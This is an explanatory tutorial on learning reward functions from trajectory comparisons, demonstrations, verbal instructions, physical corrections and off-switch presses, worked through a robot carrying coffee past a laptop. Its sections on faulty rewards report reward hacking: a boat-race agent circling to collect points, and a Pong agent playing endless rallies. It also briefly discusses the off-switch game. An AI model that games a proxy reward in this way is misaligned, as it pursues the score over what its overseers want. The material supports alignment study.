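# Learning reward functions from trajectory comparisons, demonstrations and verbal instructions

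## Reward functions and the ways people teach them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave by trying actions and receiving a score. The reward function is the rule that produces this score, giving higher numbers to more desirable states or actions. This rule is easy to write for a board game, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as 0. It is much harder to write for a task such as carrying coffee across an occupied desk, so a large body of research tries to infer the rule from what people do and say. This research often uses demonstrations of the task, choices between two recorded behaviours, and verbal instructions. It aims to learn what people actually want a robot to optimise, which may differ from the reward function someone wrote. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) call this the intended reward in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*.

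### A mug, a laptop and a person

OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introductory text, describes the basic set-up as a loop. An agent (the program, or the robot it controls) observes the state of its environment and takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is the rule that determines what the agent does in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish; a short piece of one is a segment. The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its return, and training aims to find the policy with the highest return. Many systems discount later rewards, counting them for less than earlier ones. Discounting changes little over a few steps, so the sums that follow omit it.

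Suppose a robot arm has to carry a mug of coffee across a desk, with a laptop in the way and a person sitting nearby. A state is the position of the arm, mug, laptop and person at one moment, and an action is a small movement of the arm's joints. Researchers often use scenes like this. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates an arm that carries a coffee cup past a laptop and a person, and in *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) an arm delivers a mug in a room with a table, a laptop and a person.

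Hwang and colleagues describe each state with 19 numbers, most of which are irrelevant to what any one person wants. A feature reduces that description to a measured property that might matter. In the coffee scene of Merker and colleagues, the features are the horizontal distance to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table and how upright the cup stays. A smaller example needs only three counts: the steps the mug spends above the laptop, the steps it spends near the person, and the total number of steps. Suppose the arm can take four paths.

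| Path | Steps above the laptop | Steps near the person | Length in steps | Return under the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 4 | −10 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 6 | −7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 5 | −12 |

Path A is the short way, over the laptop. B goes around the laptop on the person's side, C takes a long detour that avoids both the laptop and the person, and D crosses the laptop and passes the person.

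The last column comes from a linear reward, the form that Merker and colleagues adopt. Each feature gets a weight, and the return of a trajectory $\xi$ is

$$R(\xi) = \sum_t w^\top \phi(s_t) = w^\top \phi(\xi),$$

where $\phi(s_t)$ lists the feature values in the state at step $t$, $w$ lists the weights, and $\phi(\xi)$ is the list of features totalled over the whole trajectory. In words: multiply each count by its weight and add up. The person at this desk has the weights −2 for a step above the laptop, −0.5 for a step near them and −1 for every step of length. Path B therefore earns 0 × (−2) + 2 × (−0.5) + 6 × (−1) = −7, the best of the four.

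The linear form assumes that the rates of exchange never vary. The third step above the laptop lowers the return by as much as the first, and each is always equivalent to two extra steps of travel. The overall scale of the weights doesn't affect the ranking. Doubling all three weights doubles every return, so B still ranks first. Merker and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector at 1, which doesn't restrict how the paths can be ranked.

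### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

Someone could type in the three weights, but they would have to think of every feature that matters and weight each one correctly relative to the others, and people do both badly. A programmer who thinks only of speed, and sets only a penalty of 1 per step, gets path A, which the person at the desk values at −10. Adding a penalty for the laptop helps only if the penalty is large enough. Even with the other two weights exactly right, a penalty of 0.8 per step above the laptop gives A a score of −6.4 and B a score of −7, so the arm still takes A. It switches to B only when the penalty exceeds 1. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng illustrate this difficulty with driving, a task whose competing aims are hard to weigh against each other in an explicit formula.

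OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reward function that failed in CoastRunners, a computer game about a boat race. Researchers trained an agent on the game's score, assuming it would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and they earn nothing directly for progress around the course. The agent learned to steer the boat in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

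DeepMind (2020) explains the case as reward shaping gone wrong. Shaping means handing out rewards on the way to a goal, so that the agent does not have to stumble on the goal unaided. One kind of shaping, called potential-based, is safe. Each step there earns the change in some fixed score attached to the state, such as the distance covered along the course, and a boat that returns to where it started has gained nothing. Targets that keep reappearing have no such property, so a loop can pay indefinitely. (In OpenAI's own account nobody added the points to help the agent; they came with the game.)

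Designers are still strongly tempted to shape rewards. According to Booth, Knox and colleagues, a reward that exactly matches the true measure of a task is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and agents learn poorly from so little information. In practice, experts replace it with a denser reward, which they usually find through ad hoc trial and error.

One boat in a video game is weak evidence of a general problem, and OpenAI's post says that imperfect proxies often work well. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) gives a more general, theoretical result. It calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. Across the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random with any probabilities, two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable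 only if one of them is constant and so gives no guidance. Nearly every proxy that is slightly wrong therefore allows some policy change that raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The theorem shows only that such a change exists, and training may never find it. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the policies considered are all deterministic or come from a finite list.

### Demonstrations, instructions and comparisons

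In its post on the boat, OpenAI suggested two existing ideas, demonstrations and human feedback, as possible remedies, but warned that they might have shortcomings of their own.

A demonstration is a trajectory that the person produces to show how the task should go, for instance by guiding the arm along path B by hand. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which works back from observed, optimal behaviour to a reward function, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour. They saw it as a way to teach a machine a skill by example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also identified the central obstacle, which they called degeneracy. Any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. Abbeel and Ng then assumed an expert who tries to maximise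 a weighted sum of known features, the same linear form as in the desk example. The person demonstrating doesn't have to name any weights but does have to be able to do the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this rules out demonstrating some tasks, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one.

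Verbal instructions, such as "keep away from the laptop", take less physical effort than demonstrations but require more interpretation by the machine. Programs that turn a sentence into a plan go back at least to Terry Winograd's SHRDLU of 1970. They all need grounding, the mapping from a sentence to the trajectories it describes, and by the 2010s researchers were learning that mapping from data. In *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*, Tellex, Kollar and colleagues (2011) showed 45 people videos of a simulated robotic forklift, 22 in all, and asked them to type a command that would get an expert operator to do the same thing. They used this corpus to train a model that matches each phrase in a command to an object, place, path or action, then searches for a plan that fits a command such as "Put the tire pallet on the truck".

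A plan of this kind works only for one warehouse and one forklift. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) instead mapped commands to reward functions learned from demonstrations of various commands being carried out. The robot could then work out its own actions, and the learned model also worked in new environments and on a robot with a different set of actions. Commands can still be incomplete. "Keep away from the laptop" rules out paths A and D but doesn't show whether B or C is better.

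Of these teaching methods, trajectory comparison requires the least from people. The person watches two trajectories or segments and says which they prefer, so they need only recognise good behaviour. Work on learning from ratings and rankings was under way by 2011, mostly on small problems. The closest forerunners of Christiano and colleagues' work dealt with small discrete worlds or systems with four degrees of freedom, assumed a reward linear in hand-coded features, and asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues dropped the hand-coded features, fitted a neural network to people's choices between clips one or two seconds long, and used the result to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots. They asked for comparisons because, in some domains, people found it easier to compare two clips than to give one an absolute score. But the answer to a two-way question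 contains at most one bit of information, as Hwang and colleagues note, and learning a single reward function this way often takes thousands of questions.

People also reveal what they want in other ways, such as by pushing a robot aside or switching it off. Jeon and colleagues model all of these signals in the same way, as roughly rational choices from a set of options.

### Two rewards with the same best path

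Ng and Russell's degeneracy also appears in the desk example. Suppose a different reward gives −1 for each step above the laptop, +1 for each step near the person and −0.5 for each step of length. It rewards the arm for lingering beside the person, the opposite of what the person wants. Under this reward, path A returns −5, B −1, C −4.5 and D −3.5, so B is still the best path. If the person demonstrates B, and the learner concludes only that B is the best of the four, the demonstration fits this reward and the intended one equally well.

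Hwang and colleagues open with almost the same puzzle. From a single demonstration, a robot might infer that it should stay close to the human, avoid the laptop, do both, or do something else entirely, such as move in curves. In their simulations, each of five features has a positive, negative or zero weight, and all nonzero weights are the same size. Even this coarse scheme yields 242 different preferences.

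While the arm stays at this desk, the mistake does no harm and no test of the arm's behaviour would reveal it, because both rewards send the arm along B. Suppose the arm moves to a room without a laptop, where it can take path E, with no steps near the person and a length of 4, or path F, with 4 steps near the person and a length of 5. A recording of path B is little help there, but a set of weights can score any path anywhere, which is a large part of the reason for learning a reward function. The intended weights give E a return of −4 and F a return of −7, while the rival weights give E −2 and F +1.5. An arm that follows the rival weights therefore takes F and carries hot coffee close to the person for four of its five steps, even though E is shorter and keeps clear of them. Under the intended reward, its return is 3 points below the best available, and this shortfall is its regret.

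Ordinary teaching can produce a rival like this one. Merker and colleagues note that people have limited working memory and cannot attend to every feature at once, so their demonstrations convey some features well and others badly. In their example, someone who is showing a robot how to carry coffee hardly thinks about the robot's distance from the human. A learner that treats every detail of such demonstrations as deliberate can end up with a misleading weight on that distance.

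At the original desk, the two rewards both rank path B first but disagree about the order of the others. The intended weights rank the paths B, C, A, D, and the rival weights rank them B, D, C, A. If a person says they prefer C to D, their answer contradicts the rival weights, and nobody has to move the laptop to find this out.

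## Treating human input as a choice among options

A person's preference for path C over path D is evidence against reward weights that favor D only to the extent that the person chooses reliably. People misjudge options and make slips, so a learner needs a model of how their choices depend on the intended reward. Jeon and colleagues model a person as choosing roughly rationally from a set of options, according to the intended reward. They call this a reward-rational choice, and describe it as implicit when nobody has listed the options.

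### From a choice to a belief about rewards

The model has two ingredients. The choice set $\mathcal{C}$ contains everything the person could have done, including what they did. The grounding $\psi$ turns each option into a trajectory, or into a probability distribution over several. It is necessary because a reward function can score trajectories but not sentences or button presses. The probability that the person picks option $c$ is then

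$$P(c \mid R, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, R(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, R(\psi(c')))}.$$

In this model, called Boltzmann-rational, the probability that a person chooses an option is the exponential of β times its return, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the options. If an option stands for several trajectories, their average return replaces $R(\psi(c))$. The parameter β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably.

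Suppose the person at the desk demonstrates one of the four paths, with β = 1. Under the intended weights, the probability that they show B is 84 percent, compared with 11 percent for C, 4 percent for A and less than 1 percent for D. At β = 0.5, the probability of B falls to 60 percent.

The learner runs this model backwards with Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward and multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under that reward:

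$$P(R \mid c) \propto P(c \mid R, \mathcal{C})\, P(R).$$

Suppose the only candidates are the intended weights and the rival weights, each with a probability of 50 percent, and β is 1. A demonstration of B has a probability of 88 percent under the rival weights and only slightly less under the intended ones, so seeing it lowers the probability of the intended weights only to 49 percent. A preference for C over D has a probability of 95 percent under the intended weights and 27 percent under the rival ones, so seeing that preference instead raises the probability of the intended weights from 50 to 78 percent. Real problems have too many candidate rewards and trajectories for exact sums, so researchers approximate them or search only for the reward that fits best.

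As β grows without limit, the person always picks the best option, and each input becomes a set of inequalities:

$$R(\psi(c)) \ge R(\psi(c')) \quad \text{for every } c' \in \mathcal{C}.$$

For the choice of C over D, with weights $w_L$ for the laptop, $w_P$ for the person and $w_S$ for steps, this becomes $-3w_L - 2w_P + 4w_S \ge 0$. The left side is 3 for the intended weights and −1 for the rival ones, so this one answer eliminates the rival. A demonstration of B gives three inequalities, and both sets of weights satisfy all of them. The constraint form is easy to work with, but a single mistaken choice makes the learner discard the intended reward altogether, whereas with a finite β that reward would only lose some probability.

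### Where the formula comes from

The formula is much older than reward learning. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used its two-option form in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Setting each strength to $\exp(\beta R)$ gives the formula above. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) covers larger sets, starting from an axiom which implies that the odds between two options don't depend on which others are available. In the desk example, with β = 1, the person favours C over A by about 2.7 to 1 whether or not path B exists.

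Jeon and colleagues add a justification based on Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. If a person's choices fall short of the best available return by ε on average, many probability distributions could describe those choices. Jeon and colleagues take the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out, because any other would add an assumption about the person. This gives the Boltzmann formula, with exactly one β for each ε. Someone who picks among the four paths at random loses 2.5 on average, which corresponds to β = 0. An average loss of 1.1 corresponds to β = 0.5, and a loss of 0.4 to β = 1.

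This makes the formula a sensible default, but does not show that people choose this way. Someone who takes path C 19 percent of the time and B otherwise also loses about 0.4 on average, but never carries coffee over the laptop, which the formula predicts would happen about once in 20 runs. People also err in systematic ways that a single number like β cannot describe.

Choices alone cannot determine β, because β always multiplies the return and the data depend only on their product. Doubling all three weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. A person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can therefore produce the same data as a person with mild preferences who chooses carefully, and more data will not distinguish the two people.

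One of the two therefore has to be fixed by convention. In their gridworld experiments (small simulated worlds made of squares), Jeon and colleagues keep every weight vector at length 1. This doesn't change behaviour, since the best policy is the same at any scale. If β is fixed but the scale is left free, the scale can change which weights a demonstration favours. In the desk example, halving the rival weights lowers the probability they give to a demonstration of B from 88 to 63 percent. The demonstration slightly favoured the rival weights before, but now it counts against them, and the probability of the intended weights rises to 57 percent.

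### One formula for three kinds of data

Under this model, comparisons, demonstrations and instructions differ only in the choice set and the grounding.

| Input | Choice set | Grounding | At the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory comparison | The two trajectories on offer | Each trajectory stands for itself | C or D |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | Each trajectory stands for itself | A, B, C or D |
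| Verbal instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | All trajectories that fit the words, with equal probability | "Keep away from the laptop" stands for B and C |

Under the intended weights, "keep away from the laptop" has an average return of −8. "Keep away from me" leaves A and C, which have an average return of −9.5. With β = 1, a person choosing between these two sentences says the first 82 percent of the time. This reading of language is pragmatic rather than literal because it also uses the sentence the person didn't say as evidence.

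### Pushing the arm

Robot arms have usually treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its plan when the person lets go. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue that people often push to correct the robot, so a push is evidence about the reward. Their running example is an arm carrying a coffee mug near a seated person.

The choice set for a correction contains every displacement the person could have given the arm at that moment. The learner grounds a displacement by bending the planned trajectory through the displaced point, keeping both ends fixed and otherwise staying close to the plan. Its measure of closeness links neighbouring steps, so the path curves smoothly instead of jumping to the new point and back.

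A person's push on a robot shows where its current plan is going wrong while there is still time to change it. Losey and colleagues tested this with a seven-jointed arm that started each task with an incorrect reward function. Participants corrected it mid-task, and they preferred robots that learned from their pushes.

A push is hard to interpret because it changes several features at once. Suppose the arm sets out on path A and the person pulls it towards themselves, away from the laptop and onto path B. Path B has three fewer steps above the laptop, but it has two more near the person and is two steps longer overall. A simple learning rule shifts each weight in proportion to the change in its feature. It would rightly lower the laptop weight, but would also raise the weights on closeness and length, as if the person liked both.

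Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. To address it, they update only the feature that the person was most likely trying to change, here the laptop count. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) report that earlier experiments showed such a rule reduces unintended learning. However, if the person meant to fix two things with one push, the learner misses one of them.

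Ngui and colleagues suggest letting the person move the objects instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person edits the scene until the motion becomes acceptable, so only the object that moved can explain the edit. In one simulated test, the arm had to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. None of their models could identify which object mattered from corrections to the robot's path. One model learned roughly the right region to avoid from edits that moved the laptop away, while others learned too wide a region. The researchers generated the edits themselves, so it is still unknown how ordinary users would edit a scene.

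A person may push a robot several times, and *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues for interpreting those pushes together. In its example, a person guides a robot carrying a bag around obstacles to a dry part of a table. Any single push may fail to convey that aim, or even point away from it. A learner that treats each push as an independent choice can therefore infer the wrong objective even when the person knows exactly what they want.

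### Switching the robot off

Jeon and colleagues model the off switch as a human's choice between two options, pressing it or doing nothing. Doing nothing represents the trajectory the robot was about to complete. Pressing the switch represents the trajectory up to that moment, after which the robot stays still.

All four paths deliver the mug, so the value of delivery didn't affect their ranking, but it matters now because a stopped arm delivers nothing. Suppose delivery has a reward of 8 and standing still has a reward of 0. Path A then returns −2, while stopping after its first step, before the laptop, returns −1. If the person presses the switch, the learner can infer that the rest of path A is worse than no coffee. But it can't tell whether the problem was the laptop or the person didn't want coffee. It also gets no evidence that the person would have accepted path B, which returns +1.

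Doing nothing also counts as a choice, so a learner can draw the wrong conclusion if the person was looking at their screen instead of the robot. What a choice implies also depends on the alternatives. If the person could have pushed the robot's arm aside but switched it off instead, probably no available push was good enough. In a gridworld test by Jeon and colleagues, a learner that took the alternatives into account could rule out more reward functions from the same press of the off switch.

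The idea comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which models a robot that can either act at once or give a human the chance to switch it off. If the human is somewhat rational and the robot is uncertain what the human wants, the robot has a positive incentive to leave the switch working. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects to an earlier version of the game that models a non-rational human as one who minimises their own utility.

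### Praise and punishment

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) gives evidence against treating "good robot" as a reward of +1 and "bad robot" as −1. In its experiment, online workers trained a virtual dog whose behaviour the researchers had scripted. In the first two episodes the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. The researchers then compared the groups' feedback on the first step of the final episode. Feedback tended to be positive if the dog had behaved badly before and negative otherwise.

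Jeon and colleagues treat praise as choosing the trajectory the robot took and punishment as choosing the trajectory the person expected. Suppose the robot arm takes path C, which has a return of −9. A person who expected path A, with a return of −10, praises it, while a person with the same reward weights who expected path B, with a return of −7, punishes it. The learner can infer from the signal whether the path was better or worse than the person expected, but it cannot observe the expectation itself and will misread the signal if it guesses wrongly.

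### A hand-written reward as evidence

A reward function that someone has typed in can itself be a choice. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, call it a proxy reward and assume that the designer picked it because it produced good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. The choice set contains the proxy rewards the designer could have written. Each one stands for the behaviour it would produce in that training environment. If $\tilde{\phi}$ is the list of average feature totals from that behaviour, the probability of a proxy with weights $\tilde{w}$ is

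$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}),$$

where $w$ are the intended weights. In one approximation, the robot works out what the proxy would make it do in the training environment and then learns as if it had watched β demonstrations of that behaviour. The more it trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it imagines.

Suppose a programmer tests the arm on a desk without a laptop and writes the weights 0, −0.5 and −1. Any laptop weight would lead to the same behaviour on that desk, so the zero carries no information. When a laptop appears, a robot that takes the proxy literally calculates a return of −4 for path A and −7 for B, so it takes A and moves the coffee over the keyboard. A more careful robot might consider laptop weights of −2, 0 and 2 possible and plan for the worst case, where the return is −10 for A and −7 for B, so it takes B.

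Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulated maps of dirt and grass, then added lava that the designer had not considered. A robot that planned for the worst plausible reward entered the lava less often than one that followed the proxy literally, even when no feature identified the lava. Both did worse when the proxy scored the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. A drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

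The designers in these tests were simulated, and the method requires a good deal of knowledge about them. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates the problem, the learner must know which proxies the designer chose from and how the robot behaves in the training environment under each.

### The state of the room

People also leave evidence of their preferences without meaning to. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the way. Its instructions don't mention the vase, but someone has been walking around the room and the vase is still whole, so they probably took care not to break it. The learner considers the pasts that could have led to the present state and infers which reward would make that state likely. Jeon and colleagues recast this as a choice among possible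 states, each standing for all the human trajectories that end in it, which changes the calculation slightly.

This evidence is useful for inferring wishes that people forget to state because the world already satisfies them, and it can also reveal tasks. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, the learner received no task, saw two apples in a basket near some trees, and harvested more. In another, a battery was missing and a toy train was still running, so the learner inferred that somebody wanted the train to run and delivered the next battery.

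The learner can infer very little from things that nobody was likely to disturb. When the vase stood far from any sensible route the person could have taken, the learner gave it almost no weight and the robot broke it. When the learner was uncertain where the person had started and considered every starting point possible, some routes passed the vase, and the robot left it intact.

Results also depend on how long the learner assumes the person was there. Picking two apples in a few steps suggests that the person wants apples, while picking only two in 100 steps suggests that the person hardly cares. The method also misses wishes that are met without human effort, such as the wish for oxygen in the air. The experiments used only small gridworlds with hand-coded features and known dynamics.

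### When the learner assumes the wrong options

Of these inputs, only a comparison has options that the learner can be sure the person saw. Jeon and colleagues describe a trade-off in using implicit choice sets. The person can search through far more options than anyone could show them, so a single demonstration carries information about all the paths they passed over. But the learner has to guess what those options were, and a wrong guess can make the learned reward function worse.

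Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw a cheaper packet concludes that they like flashy wrapping and high prices.

The same thing can happen at the desk. Suppose the arm is so stiff that the person can guide it only along A or D, and they demonstrate A, the better of the two. If the learner assumes they could have shown any of the four paths, it wrongly concludes that A beats B, and in the constraint form it discards the intended weights. It still learns correctly from D that a longer path closer to the person is worse. If the learner instead assumes a choice between only A, B and C, it loses that information too. A is the worst of these three under the intended weights, so both comparisons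 the learner infers are false and move its estimate away from those weights.

Freedman and colleagues found this pattern in simulated gridworlds, where they measured how much return the robot lost by assuming the wrong choice set. The median loss was zero for every kind of error they tested, because the robot often ended up with the same best policy. The average loss was 0.23 when the assumed set contained all the person's real options plus a better one that the person didn't have. When the assumed set also left out some of the real options, the average rose to 2.06 and the worst case to 24.7. Errors can also cancel out on average, giving an expected loss of zero, if the person would make the same choice from either of two sets and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other.

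They suggest erring on the side of a large assumed set, which makes the worst kind of error less likely, but a large set can still mislead the robot. In another of their tests, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed a larger set that included a path avoiding the lava altogether. The person's best available path crossed some lava, and the robot's inferences from it were badly wrong.

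Mehta and Losey (2024), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, make a weaker assumption. Their learner slightly alters the path that the person demonstrated or corrected and assumes only that the person's version is better than the altered copies. A person who could move the arm only along A or D might still have chosen A over a slightly shakier A, so the learner need not assume that they rejected B.

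## Trajectory comparisons

A single comparison of two trajectories gives little information about the reward function, so much of the research on this method is about how to collect answers with little effort and which pairs to show.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues train a reward model and a policy side by side. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the reward that the current reward model predicts.
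2. A program picks pairs of segments from these trajectories and shows them to a person as short clips.
3. Another program fits the reward model, a neural network, to all the answers collected so far.

As the reward model improves, the policy behaves differently, and its new behaviour supplies new clips to ask about.

The person can say that one clip is better, that the two are equally good, or that they can't compare them. The learner discards the pairs that the person couldn't compare. For the others it uses the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. If $\hat r$ is the reward model, and $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two segments, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

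$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^2, a_t^2)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to predicted returns. The difference between two predicted returns works like the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings, which predicts how often one will beat the other. Training then looks for the reward model with the lowest cross-entropy loss:

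$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{i} \big[\, \mu_i \log p_i + (1 - \mu_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big].$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment of pair $i$, and $\mu_i$ is 1 if they did prefer it, 0 if they preferred the second and ½ if they called it a tie. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the person's answer, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If the person at the desk prefers path A to path D, the loss is 0.13 under the intended weights and 1.70 under the rival weights, which reward the arm for staying near the person. Training adjusts the network's parameters step by step to lower the total loss over all the answers.

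Christiano and colleagues made several adjustments to this basic method. People sometimes make mistakes even when two clips differ greatly, so they assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. This keeps the predicted probability of any answer from falling below 5 percent, which limits how far one mistake can distort the fit. Adding the same amount to the reward at every step raises the returns of two equally long clips equally, so the answers don't determine the reward's zero point. The researchers therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread.

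In the standard version of some of the robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about what it should do. Christiano and colleagues also removed these early endings so that the agent could learn the goal only from people's answers.

### Atari games and simulated robots

The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a known reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared clips, spending three to five seconds on an average pair. Each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

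With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks, although their training was less stable. In another version, a program answered the questions according to the true reward. With 1,400 of these synthetic answers, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have been better shaped, since it gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they did better. The contractors were told to prefer clips of the robot standing upright, which turned out to be useful guidance.

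The Atari games were harder and took 5,500 human answers each. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic answers were enough to match or come close to training on the true score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the agents improved a lot but never did as well as agents trained on the true score. In Qbert, agents trained on human answers failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, human answers led to better results than the true score did. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

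The method also taught behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, as they did for two of the eight robot tasks. In the main experiments, each result based on human comparisons comes from a single run. These experiments are therefore better evidence that the method can work than that it works reliably with ordinary users.

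The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. The most striking failure came when they asked for all the comparisons at the start of training and never updated the reward model afterwards. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had captured part of the true reward, for the kinds of play in the early clips. As the policy changed, it reached situations those clips didn't cover, and there were no new comparisons to correct the reward model when the agent played endless rallies.

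On the robot tasks, reward models trained to predict comparisons worked much better than ones trained to predict the true total reward of each clip, probably because the size of the reward varies widely, which makes the totals hard to fit. On the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

### What two poor paths can reveal

Suppose the learner at the desk again gives the intended and the rival weights equal probability, with β = 1. It shows the person paths A and B, and the person prefers B. This answer has a probability of 95 percent under the intended weights and 98 percent under the rival ones, so the probability of the intended weights falls only from 50 to 49 percent.

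If the learner shows A and D instead, the person prefers A. That answer has a probability of 88 percent under the intended weights and 18 percent under the rival ones, so it raises the probability of the intended weights to 83 percent. This comparison is far more useful, even though both paths carry coffee over the laptop and the arm should take neither. Both rewards rank B highest, so they predict the same answer for any pair that includes it. They differ in how bad they make the other paths, and only a comparison between two of those paths can show that difference.

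Unlike a demonstration, a comparison can show the person bad behaviour without anyone having to perform it. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the first clips came from an untrained policy, which moves more or less at random.

### Choosing which pair to show

If some pairs are much more useful than others, the learner should look for them. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for doing so, which assumes that the reward is linear in known features and keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights. Each answer lowers the probability of the weights under which that answer was unlikely, and the method looks for the question expected to remove the most probability. It also generates its own trajectory pairs, subject to the physics of the system, instead of picking from a fixed collection. In a simulated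 driving task, it approached the intended reward faster than methods that chose questions passively or didn't generate them.

This approach is called volume removal. In symbols, it picks the question $Q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\,1 - P(q \mid Q, w)\,\big],$$

where $q$ is the person's answer and $w$ the weights. For each possible answer, every candidate set of weights keeps a fraction $P(q \mid Q, w)$ of its probability and loses the rest. The formula averages this loss over the candidates and over the answers that the learner expects.

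Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this formula. If the learner shows the same trajectory twice, the person has to pick at random. Each answer then has a probability of one half under every set of weights, so either answer halves the probability of every set. No two-way question can score higher, yet the learner gains nothing, because the relative probabilities of the sets stay the same. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually stopped at a more useful one.

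Even when the two options differ, the formula can favour questions that people find hard to answer. In Bıyık and colleagues' example, a robot is learning how fast it should move, and treats all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. To split the range in half, it asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which hardly anyone could tell apart.

Their alternative is to maximise information gain:

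$$H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\, H(q \mid w, Q).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term measures the learner's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's weights, which is high when the person finds the two options almost equally good. A good question therefore has an answer that the learner can't predict but the person can give easily.

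The desk example shows how far the two criteria can differ. The table uses the same two candidate rewards, equally likely, with β = 1.

| Pair shown | Chance of choosing the first, intended weights | Chance of choosing the first, rival weights | Volume removed | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and an identical copy | 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0 |
| A and D | 88% | 18% | 0.498 | 0.39 |
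| C and D | 95% | 27% | 0.475 | 0.41 |
| C and A | 73% | 62% | 0.438 | 0.01 |
| B and A | 95% | 98% | 0.063 | 0.005 |

Volume removal ranks the identical pair first and scores C against A almost as highly as C against D. The answer to C against A is hard to predict, with an entropy of 0.91 bits, but 0.90 of those bits come from the person's own uncertainty, because they see little difference between the two paths whatever their weights. Information gain therefore scores C against A close to zero.

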